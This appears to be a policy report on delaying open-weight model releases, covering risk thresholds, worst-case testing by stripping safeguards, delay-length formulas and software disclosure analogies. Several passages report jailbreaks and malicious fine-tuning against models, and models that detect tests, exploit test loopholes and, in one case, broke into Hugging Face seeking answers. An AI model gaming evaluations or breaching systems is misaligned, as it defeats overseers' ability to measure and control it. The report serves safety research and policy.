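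- *Deployment environment* is where and under what conditions people run the model, including what oversight exists.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, an operator's mistake or the model's own misbehavior.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without safeguards, especially any ability whose absence would stop an attack.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better network security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

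The first three also appear in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In the open-weight framework, a model crosses the threshold when those three together exceed what societal resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and recommend an overall judgment, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same model.

They argue that the threshold for treating a capability as dangerous should be lower for open models, because publication removes the host's controls and gives the model to everyone at once, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's.

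As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people a year try to use a model in an attack, and 10% would succeed if nobody intervened. Ten attacks would succeed if the weights were public, but only one if a host stopped nine attempts in ten. To keep the number at one, an open model would have to be weak enough that only 1% of attempts succeeded, and weaker still if publication attracted more attackers.

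If the trigger accounts for resilience, the decision about the same model can change over time. A model might be too dangerous to publish in March but acceptable in September if defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. This is probably the best argument for delaying release rather than refusing it permanently, but it works only if defenses improve faster than attackers find other tools.

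It also partly answers Ben Brooks's objection in AI Frontiers that regulators fixate on safeguards inside models. He points out that social media platforms moderate content, security companies fix vulnerabilities, and sellers of fertilizer or synthetic DNA control access to dangerous materials. Tse and colleagues would count such protections as resilience, though their strength remains in dispute.

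The framework then sorts models into three zones, each with a release decision:

- *Green:* the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies them. It still has to document the model and watch for harm afterwards.
- *Yellow:* the developer restricts or stages the release. It might give access to vetted researchers and auditors, approve particular uses, or host the model while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
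- *Red:* the developer suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation. If a model turns out to belong here after publication, only measures by the wider ecosystem remain.

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because identity checks and filters can make a model there safe enough to host but not to publish. Hosting the model during the evaluation is in effect a closed period, though the framework sets no length for it.

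Tse and colleagues compare a model with others mainly to decide how much testing it needs. A model about as capable as the best closed models gets standardized evaluations, while one far below them gets a simplified check. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, architecture, tools or release mode. A developer that judged a model safe to host therefore could not reuse that result when it published the weights.

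### Openness in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* also ties openness to risk, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want public AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with experts in fields such as biosecurity. Developers would then open a model only if there was credible evidence that its risks could be managed. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, write mainly for developers and accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

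Their main example of the current inconsistency is from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights were public, scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk measures, so the comparison does not establish that R1 was equally dangerous.

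Most models would remain open under the proposal. For models above a threshold, credentialed researchers could download the weights under security rules like those of UK Biobank, a medical database, or work with the model in an environment that keeps the weights hidden. The second option is safer because it creates no extra copies. The proposal also raises the possibility that the most capable models might eventually fit no safe open tier, in which case their waiting period would have no planned end.

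Toh and Jain go further and rule out public weights for their top tier. They would place a model in the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid a higher tier by staying just under a threshold, because the model would have to stay under it on all four measures. They would prefer an independent evaluation body to assign the tiers, because they think developers would be fast but their ratings unverified, while regulators would have the authority but be slow.

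### How a baseline drifts

Small increases that add up across releases are a particular problem for a relative trigger. In a hypothetical test, novices plan the steps of a biological attack, and 20% succeed with the best open model. A rule exempts a new model from delay if it raises this figure by no more than 3 percentage points. Experts would regard a total rise of more than 16 points, to above 36%, as unacceptable, but the rule doesn't limit the total rise. Six developers then publish one model each, a month apart.

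| Developer (hypothetical) | Novices who succeed | Rise over the best open model | Relative test | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 3 points | Pass | 3 points |
| B | 26% | 3 points | Pass | 6 points |
| C | 29% | 3 points | Pass | 9 points |
| D | 32% | 3 points | Pass | 12 points |
| E | 35% | 3 points | Pass | 15 points |
| F | 38% | 3 points | Pass | 18 points |

The rule would have delayed a single developer that went directly from 20% to 38%, but here six developers reach the same level without any delay and without breaking the rule.

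GovAI calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and also describes a faster version. If A had ignored the rule and published a model at 38% in the first month, the other five could have matched it immediately, and each would have had a measured rise of zero. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects making open releases depend on comparisons with a developer's earlier releases, calling that "a slippery slope".

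### Ceilings, reviews and budgets

The simplest remedy is an absolute ceiling alongside the relative test. A ceiling of 36% would stop F, but not reliably if the measurement could be wrong by 3 points, because F's model might then score 35%. Lowering the ceiling to 33% would catch F even with that error, but would probably also delay E, whose model is acceptable. The relative test is still useful below the ceiling because it would catch a sudden jump from 20% to 34%, for which defenders would have had no time to prepare.

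In a report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum notes that static standards, such as a fixed ceiling, are consistent but could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, while standards that move with the market allow "risk creep". The Forum does not choose between them.

Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether cumulative trends have shifted the right threshold. In the example, reviewers meeting every six months would discover the problem just after F had published. If they met quarterly, they would see the 9-point rise after C, in time to tighten the rule. Calling a review whenever the best open model had risen by 6 points would be safer still, because there would be one after B and another after D, however quickly B and D published.

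Software engineers face a similar problem when each update makes a program slightly worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests comparing every version with a fixed reference, limiting the total change, or setting a target for the whole sequence, but it doesn't test these options. Keeping the reference at 20% and the allowance at 3 points would stop B. A limit of 12 points on the total change would let A to D publish and stop E.

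Such a budget works like a ceiling at 32%, but people can agree on it before they agree on what level would be catastrophic. However, these six developers share one budget, whereas a software company has its own, so each developer has a reason to publish before the others use it up.

Someone also has to track the figures used to trigger a delay. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. A platform like this could supply the figures for a review, but a regulator or an agreement among developers would still be needed to impose a delay based on them.

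### When equivalent weights are already public

A trigger can also stay in force too long. Suppose F publishes its weights despite the ceiling, and a seventh developer, G, then finishes a model that also scores 38%. An absolute trigger with no exception would still make G wait. The delay would do little to stop attackers, who could download F's weights, and G's intended users would go without whatever its model does better.

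One precedent for an exception is that some companies' rules let them weaken their own safeguards after a rival's release. Under OpenAI's version, as GovAI quotes it, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's model is similarly dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition would have little effect if both developers release open weights, since users can remove the safeguards from either model.

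GovAI doubts that such exceptions leave total risk unchanged. The risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the other model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. Two open models come closer to meeting these conditions than a closed and an open one, because someone who can run F's weights can often run G's, and evaluators can test both directly. But G's model might be better known, cheaper to run, or stronger at a step where F's fails. Accidents such as harmful medical advice would also increase with the number of users.

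One workable exception would let G match F but not exceed it. G could publish at 38%, but a model at 41% would have to wait. An evaluator would have to confirm that the two models match on the dangerous ability itself, after trying equally hard to elicit it from both, because models with similar general benchmark scores could differ greatly in that ability. The baseline could rise only when someone broke the rule, though each violation would let everyone else publish at the new level. A closed model should not set the baseline, since its provider can still restrict or withdraw it.

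## Testing the model as its downloaders could run it

If a model's capability determines whether a waiting period applies, the model has to be tested, and developers usually test a model in the form in which they sell it. Those tests are not enough to decide whether to release the weights openly, because people who download them can remove the protections and train the model further. A review before open release therefore has to estimate the most that a capable downloader could do with the weights.

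### What tests of a hosted model leave out

A hosted model runs behind filters and monitoring on the provider's servers. A developer can publish similar filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running the model can easily disable them. If a filter blocked most of the harmful requests in a test, the result is weak evidence of how the model will respond after its weights are published.

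A model's safety training is released with its weights, but it can fail even before anyone modifies them. Using only DeepSeek's API, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, yet their attacks on its safeguards succeeded 98–100% of the time and took at most two and a half hours each to prepare. Attackers who have the weights can go further by modifying them, and Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make that work onerous. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting the model to their own purposes.

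OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a reviewer who tests only the released version of a model can greatly underestimate its risk. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, human experts scored about 20% and the released model scored about 0%, because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology, and that copy scored higher than the experts.

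OpenAI could have corrected such a mistake in a hosted model, as it did in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. People download the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

### The order of a review

A thorough review has five steps, which combine the advice of Tse and colleagues with what OpenAI and another American developer, Thinking Machines Lab, have done in practice:

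1. *Test without guardrails.* Reviewers switch off the filters and run the bare model, with tools that a downloader would probably add, such as a web browser.
2. *Estimate the worst case.* A skilled team modifies a copy so that it stops refusing and performs as well as possible in dangerous fields, then repeats the tests. The team has to keep this copy secure, and OpenAI did not publish its modified versions of gpt-oss.
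3. *Compare with existing models.* Reviewers give the same tests to the best open and closed models. Ideally they would put equal effort into modifying the open ones.
4. *Get outside testing.* Outside testers of an open model need its weights and internal states, because they cannot judge the effects of tampering through an API alone.
5. *Write down the uncertainty and the decision.* The record should state which attackers the reviewers had in mind, how wrong the estimates could be, and why the developer chose to publish or wait.

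The second step is the hardest. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case capabilities, since someone might always get more out of it. Tse and colleagues think simulated tampering gives a better idea of the upper bound. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous capability in larger models, so skipping this step is riskiest for the models most likely to face a delay. But nobody has a rigorous method yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment but says it remains unclear how to estimate the results under realistic conditions.

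The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Even a good estimate of the open model's own capability would not account for this harm.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a team at OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model. The team assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's most effective training methods, the team produced a version that refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities, and then tried to maximize performance in biology and hacking.

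In biology, the team compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, on four internal tests. The modified model scored one point higher on one test and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified model was generally stronger than the three open models tested, but it did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, then ran four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

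The extra training made little difference in hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the hardest competition-style challenges. In simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless the testers gave them hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

The study is better evidence of how gpt-oss compares with other open models than of its absolute risk. OpenAI did not modify the other models, so it underestimated their capabilities, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But OpenAI used simple tools and fairly little training data for dangerous tasks, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Some results also had margins of error several percentage points wide.

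The hacking results are the most out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Open models trail closed ones by only months. A developer can no longer expect a frontier model to fail to carry out a complete attack, and OpenAI's finding that further training adds little may not hold for models with better general skills. OpenAI also left out self-improvement, the third category of risk that it tracks, because its models were not close to a high level. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026) listed automated AI research among the strengths of a model whose weights the company planned to publish, so a repeat of the study would probably have to cover self-improvement.

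### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and audio, on July 15, 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether publication would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

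The company first ran its own tests. These covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages paired with harmless ones that looked similar. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models. Four outside organizations then got early access:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
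- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI, where Struppek and colleagues work, tried to elicit help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Finally, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes variants fine-tuned to suppress refusals, which the company used to estimate, as a worst case, what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling offered no material uplift beyond that of other open models. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same kinds of tests and the same conclusion for a smaller model, released on July 30.

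The conclusion is plausible, because better open models were already available. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8%, while GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, scored 82.7%. But the conclusion is relative to existing open models, a baseline that shifts with new releases, so it would hold even if those models were already too dangerous.

The company also found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play, and it advised developers to add filters. Filters would protect the users of a well-run app, but attackers running their own copy of the model would leave them out.

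### Results that reassure too much

Reviewers can easily overrate safeguards if they choose an easy test. On StrongREJECT, a common test of whether models refuse harmful requests, all nine models in Thinking Machines Lab's comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 98.6% on that test but only 36.0% on the adversarial part of another, FORTRESS, and Struppek and colleagues got past its safeguards almost every time. None of these three results covers a retrained version of the model.

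Safeguards designed to resist retraining can also pass a short test but fail against an attacker who trains the model for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defenses erode as training continues. According to the paper, the attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still fluent and useful. After each round of training, reviewers therefore have to measure how closely the model fits harmful answers and how well it still performs general tasks. A defense works if it keeps the fit to harmful answers low or makes general performance collapse.

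Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising, because a downloader cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never had. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning much better than models patched afterwards. But the result depends on how the developer filters the data. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information, which is another reason to test a model with web access.

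Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model can seem safer than it is if it behaves better during tests, or more capable if it finds the answers online. OpenAI blocked websites containing solutions to its hacking challenges and saw no cheating through the browser. A year later, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers. Reviewers who remove a model's safeguards therefore also need to contain it.

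Careful tests therefore leave more doubt about an open model than about a hosted one, and Tse and colleagues want developers to report this added uncertainty. In practice, tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic, which tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively but in February 2026 still could not rule out that it might help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

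### How the answer depends on who downloads

Reviewers who test for "the most that a capable downloader could get" need to specify how capable that downloader is. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that most described attackers vaguely, with labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". The company Magic gave one of the clearest descriptions, of an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who had three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no description.

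Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Applied to the attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, it shows which assumptions the company stated and which it left open:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | OpenAI's assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts | Redefines what is possible | Can modify weights (fourth of five tiers) |
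| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Can collect specialist data; otherwise unstated |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more | Unstated |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Strong training infrastructure; no mention of a laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1–10 million |
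| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Unstated |

Struppek and colleagues imitated attackers who had little skill and needed only an afternoon, so these attackers would be near the bottom of most rows.

These differences change what a test result means. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws could pay for that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before then.

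Participants' prior knowledge also matters, because experts need less help from a model than novices do. In a trial Zhang describes, novices with access to leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. The difference might have been much smaller with trained virologists.

Hardware also limits who can use the weights directly. The full version of Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, while a compressed version of Inkling-Small fits on a single high-end Nvidia chip.

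Novices can download a copy of the model that a skilled team has already stripped of its safeguards, so reviewers should not assume that each attacker works alone. The most informative test may therefore be to give novices a copy that experts have modified. The result also matters for deciding whether to delay release, because novices are less likely than well-funded teams to have a substitute for the model.

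### How long a review takes

Developers rarely say how long their tests took, though a few dates give clues. The tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio ended before Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, at least 25 days after those tests ended, having postponed the release to do more safety testing. Thinking Machines Lab began hosted access to a more recent model, Inkling 2 Small, on November 5, 2026, and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished. Neither case shows when testing began.

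Developers can do much of the work before a model is finished. OpenAI used a near-final version of gpt-oss for its study. Developers can also write the tests, measure how human experts do on them and sign agreements with outside testers months ahead. The review then needs to last only long enough to modify the finished weights, repeat the most important tests, let outsiders do the same and act on the findings. Judging by the Inkling 2 Small schedule, one or two weeks might be enough for a model well behind the best open ones. A model ahead of every open rival would probably need longer, because if the results were unclear, reviewers would have no comparable release to judge it against.

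The most patient attackers can work for longer than any review can last. An attacker in Zhang's top tier has more than six months, and reviewers with a few weeks can make up for the shorter time only with more money, better data and more skilled people.

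## Setting the length of the delay

Once a developer or regulator decides to delay the release of a model's weights, someone has to choose how long the delay should last. Commey gives a formula for the most that a delay can achieve, based on how fast defenders install protection and how fast attackers find a substitute. Software companies have worked to similar deadlines for years when fixing security flaws, and their recent record suggests that defenders are often slow.

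### The race a delay has to win

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get early access to a model, and the public gets the weights after a time τ. Early access protects people only once the defenders have found a weakness, written and tested a fix, and installed it. Commey defines the window as successful only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the weights are released. If attackers get an equivalent model in week five, a fix installed in week six gives no head start, even if the weights stay private for a year.

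Commey assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate of μ per year, so they take 1/μ years on average. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at the rate λ_S, and neither side's progress affects the other's. The chance of success then follows in three steps:

1. The chance that defenders finish during a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt.
2. The chance that attackers still lack a substitute at time t is e^(−λ_S t).
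3. Multiplying the two gives the chance that defenders finish at that moment and are ahead. Adding this up over every moment from 0 to τ gives the total.

The result is Commey's Proposition 5:

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the weights were never released. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by time τ. A longer delay increases only the part in brackets, so P can never exceed the fraction.

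In Commey's illustrative baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ_S is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers almost thirteen. In another of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months.

| Delay | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 90 days | 42% | 7% |
| Six months | 60% | 10% |
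| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No end date | 72% | 11% |

At the baseline rates, a two-week delay, about as long as Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, would rarely be enough. Each additional week helps less than the one before. The first week adds 4.6 percentage points to the chance of success, a week added to a 90-day delay adds 2.0, and a week added to a one-year delay adds 0.15. In the second example, attackers usually win no matter how long the developer waits.

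Helping defenders work faster is better than giving them more time. If they worked twice as fast, a 90-day delay would succeed 65% of the time instead of 42%. Doubling the delay to 180 days would raise the figure only to 59%, because attackers would also have longer to find a substitute.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of short delays. A constant rate means that some defenders finish on the first day, but if testing and installing a fix always takes at least a month, a two-week delay cannot succeed. Commey's calculation also describes one typical deployment and leaves out fixes that don't work, uneven installation and leaks from the selected defenders. A 42% chance therefore does not mean that 42% of vulnerable systems would be safe.

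### Why 1.72 years is not a recommendation

The best delay in Commey's full welfare model was 1.72 years. The head start cannot explain why it was so long, because the chance of success reaches 70% after one year and cannot exceed 72%. In the model, while the weights stay private, opportunistic misuse is only about a tenth as high as after a safeguarded release, and the loss from irreversibility has not yet occurred. These benefits last as long as the developer waits, so they pushed the optimum toward the two-year maximum.

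Small changes in the inputs can also change the best delay greatly. For some inputs where attackers find substitutes more than about 2.2 times as fast as defenders, the best delay is either a few days or almost two years. Either delay improves welfare by less than 0.01 units over immediate release, so the calculation gives almost no guidance on length in these cases.

A simpler calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that a head start is worth V, that it is the only benefit of waiting, and that each year of waiting costs c. The developer should keep waiting until another day's increase in the chance of success is worth no more than the day costs, which gives:

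τ* = ln(Vμ/c) / (μ + λ_S)

If Vμ is less than c, the best delay is zero. At the baseline rates, the best delay is 97 days if a year of waiting costs as much as the head start is worth, 170 days if it costs half as much, and 24 days if it costs twice as much. With Commey's slow defenders and fast attackers, the 97-day delay would fall to zero. Commey proves that if the head start is the only benefit and every delay has a cost, the best delay shrinks toward zero as attackers find substitutes faster.

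### Deadlines for software flaws

Researchers who discover a flaw in someone else's software face a similar decision. If they publish the details immediately, attackers can use the flaw before the vendor fixes it. If they never publish, the vendor may leave it unfixed while someone else finds it. The usual compromise is an embargo, in which the researchers share the details only with the vendor for a fixed period and the vendor is expected to release a patch in that time. Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure, except that the risk during the delay is that attackers find a substitute for the model, rather than that someone independently rediscovers the flaw.

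Economic research suggests that a longer embargo is not always safer. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets the embargo and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society because its customers bear part of the harm from attacks. The public body can therefore do better by shortening the embargo, which pushes the vendor to work faster.

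In Commey's formula, the defenders' speed doesn't depend on the deadline. If it does in practice, a shorter delay could work just as well. At the baseline rates, a 60-day delay would match a 90-day one if the earlier deadline cut defenders' average finishing time from 146 days to about 100.

For years, the standard embargo on details of a software flaw was 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a "90+30" policy in 2021. A vendor had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if it met the deadline, users had another 30 days to install the patch before the team published the details (Willis, 2025). Some open-source projects allow much less time. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) mentions a 14-day limit for flaws that researchers report through one group of security mailing lists.

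In November 2026, two of the best-known organizations that find software flaws announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Project Zero will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

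AI caused both changes. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that language models help attackers find flaws sooner and make it more likely that several people will discover the same one. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a 2026 case in which a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but others who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours. In Commey's terms, λ_S has risen, and a long embargo now gives less protection.

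### How long patches take to reach users

A vendor's patch protects people only after they install it. Willis describes another gap before that, when the maker of a component such as a phone chip has a fix but the phone's manufacturer has not yet included it in an update. Attackers can use this time, because a patch reveals the flaw in the old code. Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears.

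Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public tracker, lists 57 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and that vendors had fixed by November 3. The median fix took 42 days, and the slowest took 101. Only 19 of the 57 fixes came within 30 days, the deadline planned for 2028. These figures leave out the slowest cases, six flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

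The tracker has much less information about users. For 11 of the 57 flaws, it gives the date when the first known device received protection, which in each case was the day of the fix. The date is unknown for the other 46. Even a complete list of these dates would not show when most devices became safe.

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software is closer to what defenders would do during a closed period. Claude models find possible flaws, and people check many of them and report them to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that already had patches. Maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

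The backlog then grew. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, Anthropic's own dashboard showed 5,087 reports and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days, maintainers fixed 532 flaws while an average of about 3,000 were waiting. That is a rate of roughly 0.4 per year, far below Commey's baseline of 2.5 and close to that of the slow defenders in the second example. If defenders worked at this pace and attackers stayed at the baseline rate, a 90-day delay would succeed 8% of the time, and no delay could succeed more than 30% of the time.

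This estimate is rough. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release unannounced, and its count includes minor flaws and unchecked reports, so maintainers probably fix serious flaws faster than the estimate suggests. But a patch can take months to reach users after its release. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is more skeptical of the data as a whole. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details.

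Organizations can be much faster at fixing their own code because they don't have to report each flaw to an outside maintainer and wait. Anthropic reported that in the first three weeks of its Claude Security tool, business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A delay long enough for a large company to secure its own systems may therefore be too short for the open-source software it relies on.

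### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

An embargo on disclosing a software flaw covers only that flaw, and a good patch ends the danger from it. Defenders can never fully prepare for a model that has a general ability to find flaws, because it can also find them in software that nobody has written yet. At most, they can fix the flaws it finds now and get used to fixing new ones faster. A developer choosing the length of a delay has to decide how much of that work is enough.

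No single vendor can make all the fixes, either. A flaw in Windows is Microsoft's responsibility, but a capable model threatens thousands of programs, many of them maintained by a few volunteers, along with the organizations that have to install the fixes. Shared institutions can help a little. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes Akrites, a project that the Linux Foundation launched in June with about 20 founding members to give critical open-source projects a shared security response team.

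Ending the waiting period also has different effects for software flaws and model weights. When researchers publish an unfixed flaw, they warn users of the affected program, who can switch it off or block access to it. Publishing a model's weights gives useful tools to defenders who didn't have early access, but also to opportunistic attackers. The move from 90-day to 30-day embargoes is therefore weak evidence for a 30-day limit on holding back weights, though it does suggest that developers should not expect a secret advantage in hacking to last long.

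### Biology needs a separate calculation

Biological defenses probably need a longer delay than software defenses. Defenders can write and install a software patch in days if they have to, but new medicines need trials, factories and distribution. The first authorization of a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine came almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, despite enormous funding. Dario Amodei's reply to the open letter is based on this difference.

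Suppose biological defenses take three years on average and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. A 90-day delay would then succeed 7% of the time and a one-year delay 19%, and no delay, however long, would succeed more than 26% of the time. Nobody has measured either rate for biology, and the attackers' rate could easily differ from the one for hacking.

Early access to the model may also matter less for defending against biological attacks than for software, where defenders can use the model to find the same flaws that attackers would find. Vaccine makers cannot prepare for an engineered virus in the same way, because they don't know which one an attacker would choose. They and governments can build only general protections in advance, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Governments can start on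 these before any particular model exists, so delaying one model by a few months adds little time.

Publishing the weights releases all of a model's abilities at once, so the developer has to wait until the slowest relevant defense is ready. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold in both hacking and biology, a 90-day delay chosen for software defenses leaves the biological risk almost unchanged. The developer could keep the weights private indefinitely, or train a version without the dangerous biological knowledge and release it after the shorter delay.

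### A date or a milestone

The simplest rule is to publish on a fixed date. Everyone can plan around it, outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept its promise, and a company that earns money from hosted access cannot quietly extend its exclusive period. Project Zero has moved further toward fixed dates. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the team will now publish a flaw's details after the deadline whether or not a patch exists. Silvanovich explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with each vendor over whether a flaw is really fixed or deserves extra time.

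A set date can pass with nothing done, as happened with the six unfixed flaws on Project Zero's tracker. A developer that published weights on such a date would have imposed the full drawbacks of waiting and gained almost no protection. Whoever sets the date may also ignore it. In June, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had not yet revealed ten flaws that were past its own 90-day deadline.

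Commey prefers milestones and suggests four kinds: tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software needs, and support for organizations that could not otherwise install a fix. A milestone depends on protection, so the wait is shorter when defenders work quickly. But the milestone may never be met. Defenders might lack money or staff, and those with early access might enjoy having a tool that others don't. The developer might also prefer to keep selling hosted access.

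The wording of a milestone can affect whether defenders appear to be getting closer to it. Between May and November, the share of the flaws Anthropic had reported that were patched rose from 6% to 12%, while the number without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. A developer waiting for a certain percentage to be patched would have seen progress, but one waiting for the backlog to fall below 1,000 would have been further from its goal. Defenders could also reach a percentage sooner by searching for flaws less thoroughly. One solution is to freeze the list of flaws early in the delay and count how many important systems have installed the patches.

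A hybrid rule would publish the weights when defenders reach the milestone or on a set deadline, whichever comes first. At the baseline rates in Commey's model, a fixed six-month delay has a 60% chance of success. Ending the delay as soon as defenders finish, with a maximum of six months, has the same chance of success but reduces the average wait from 183 days to 104.

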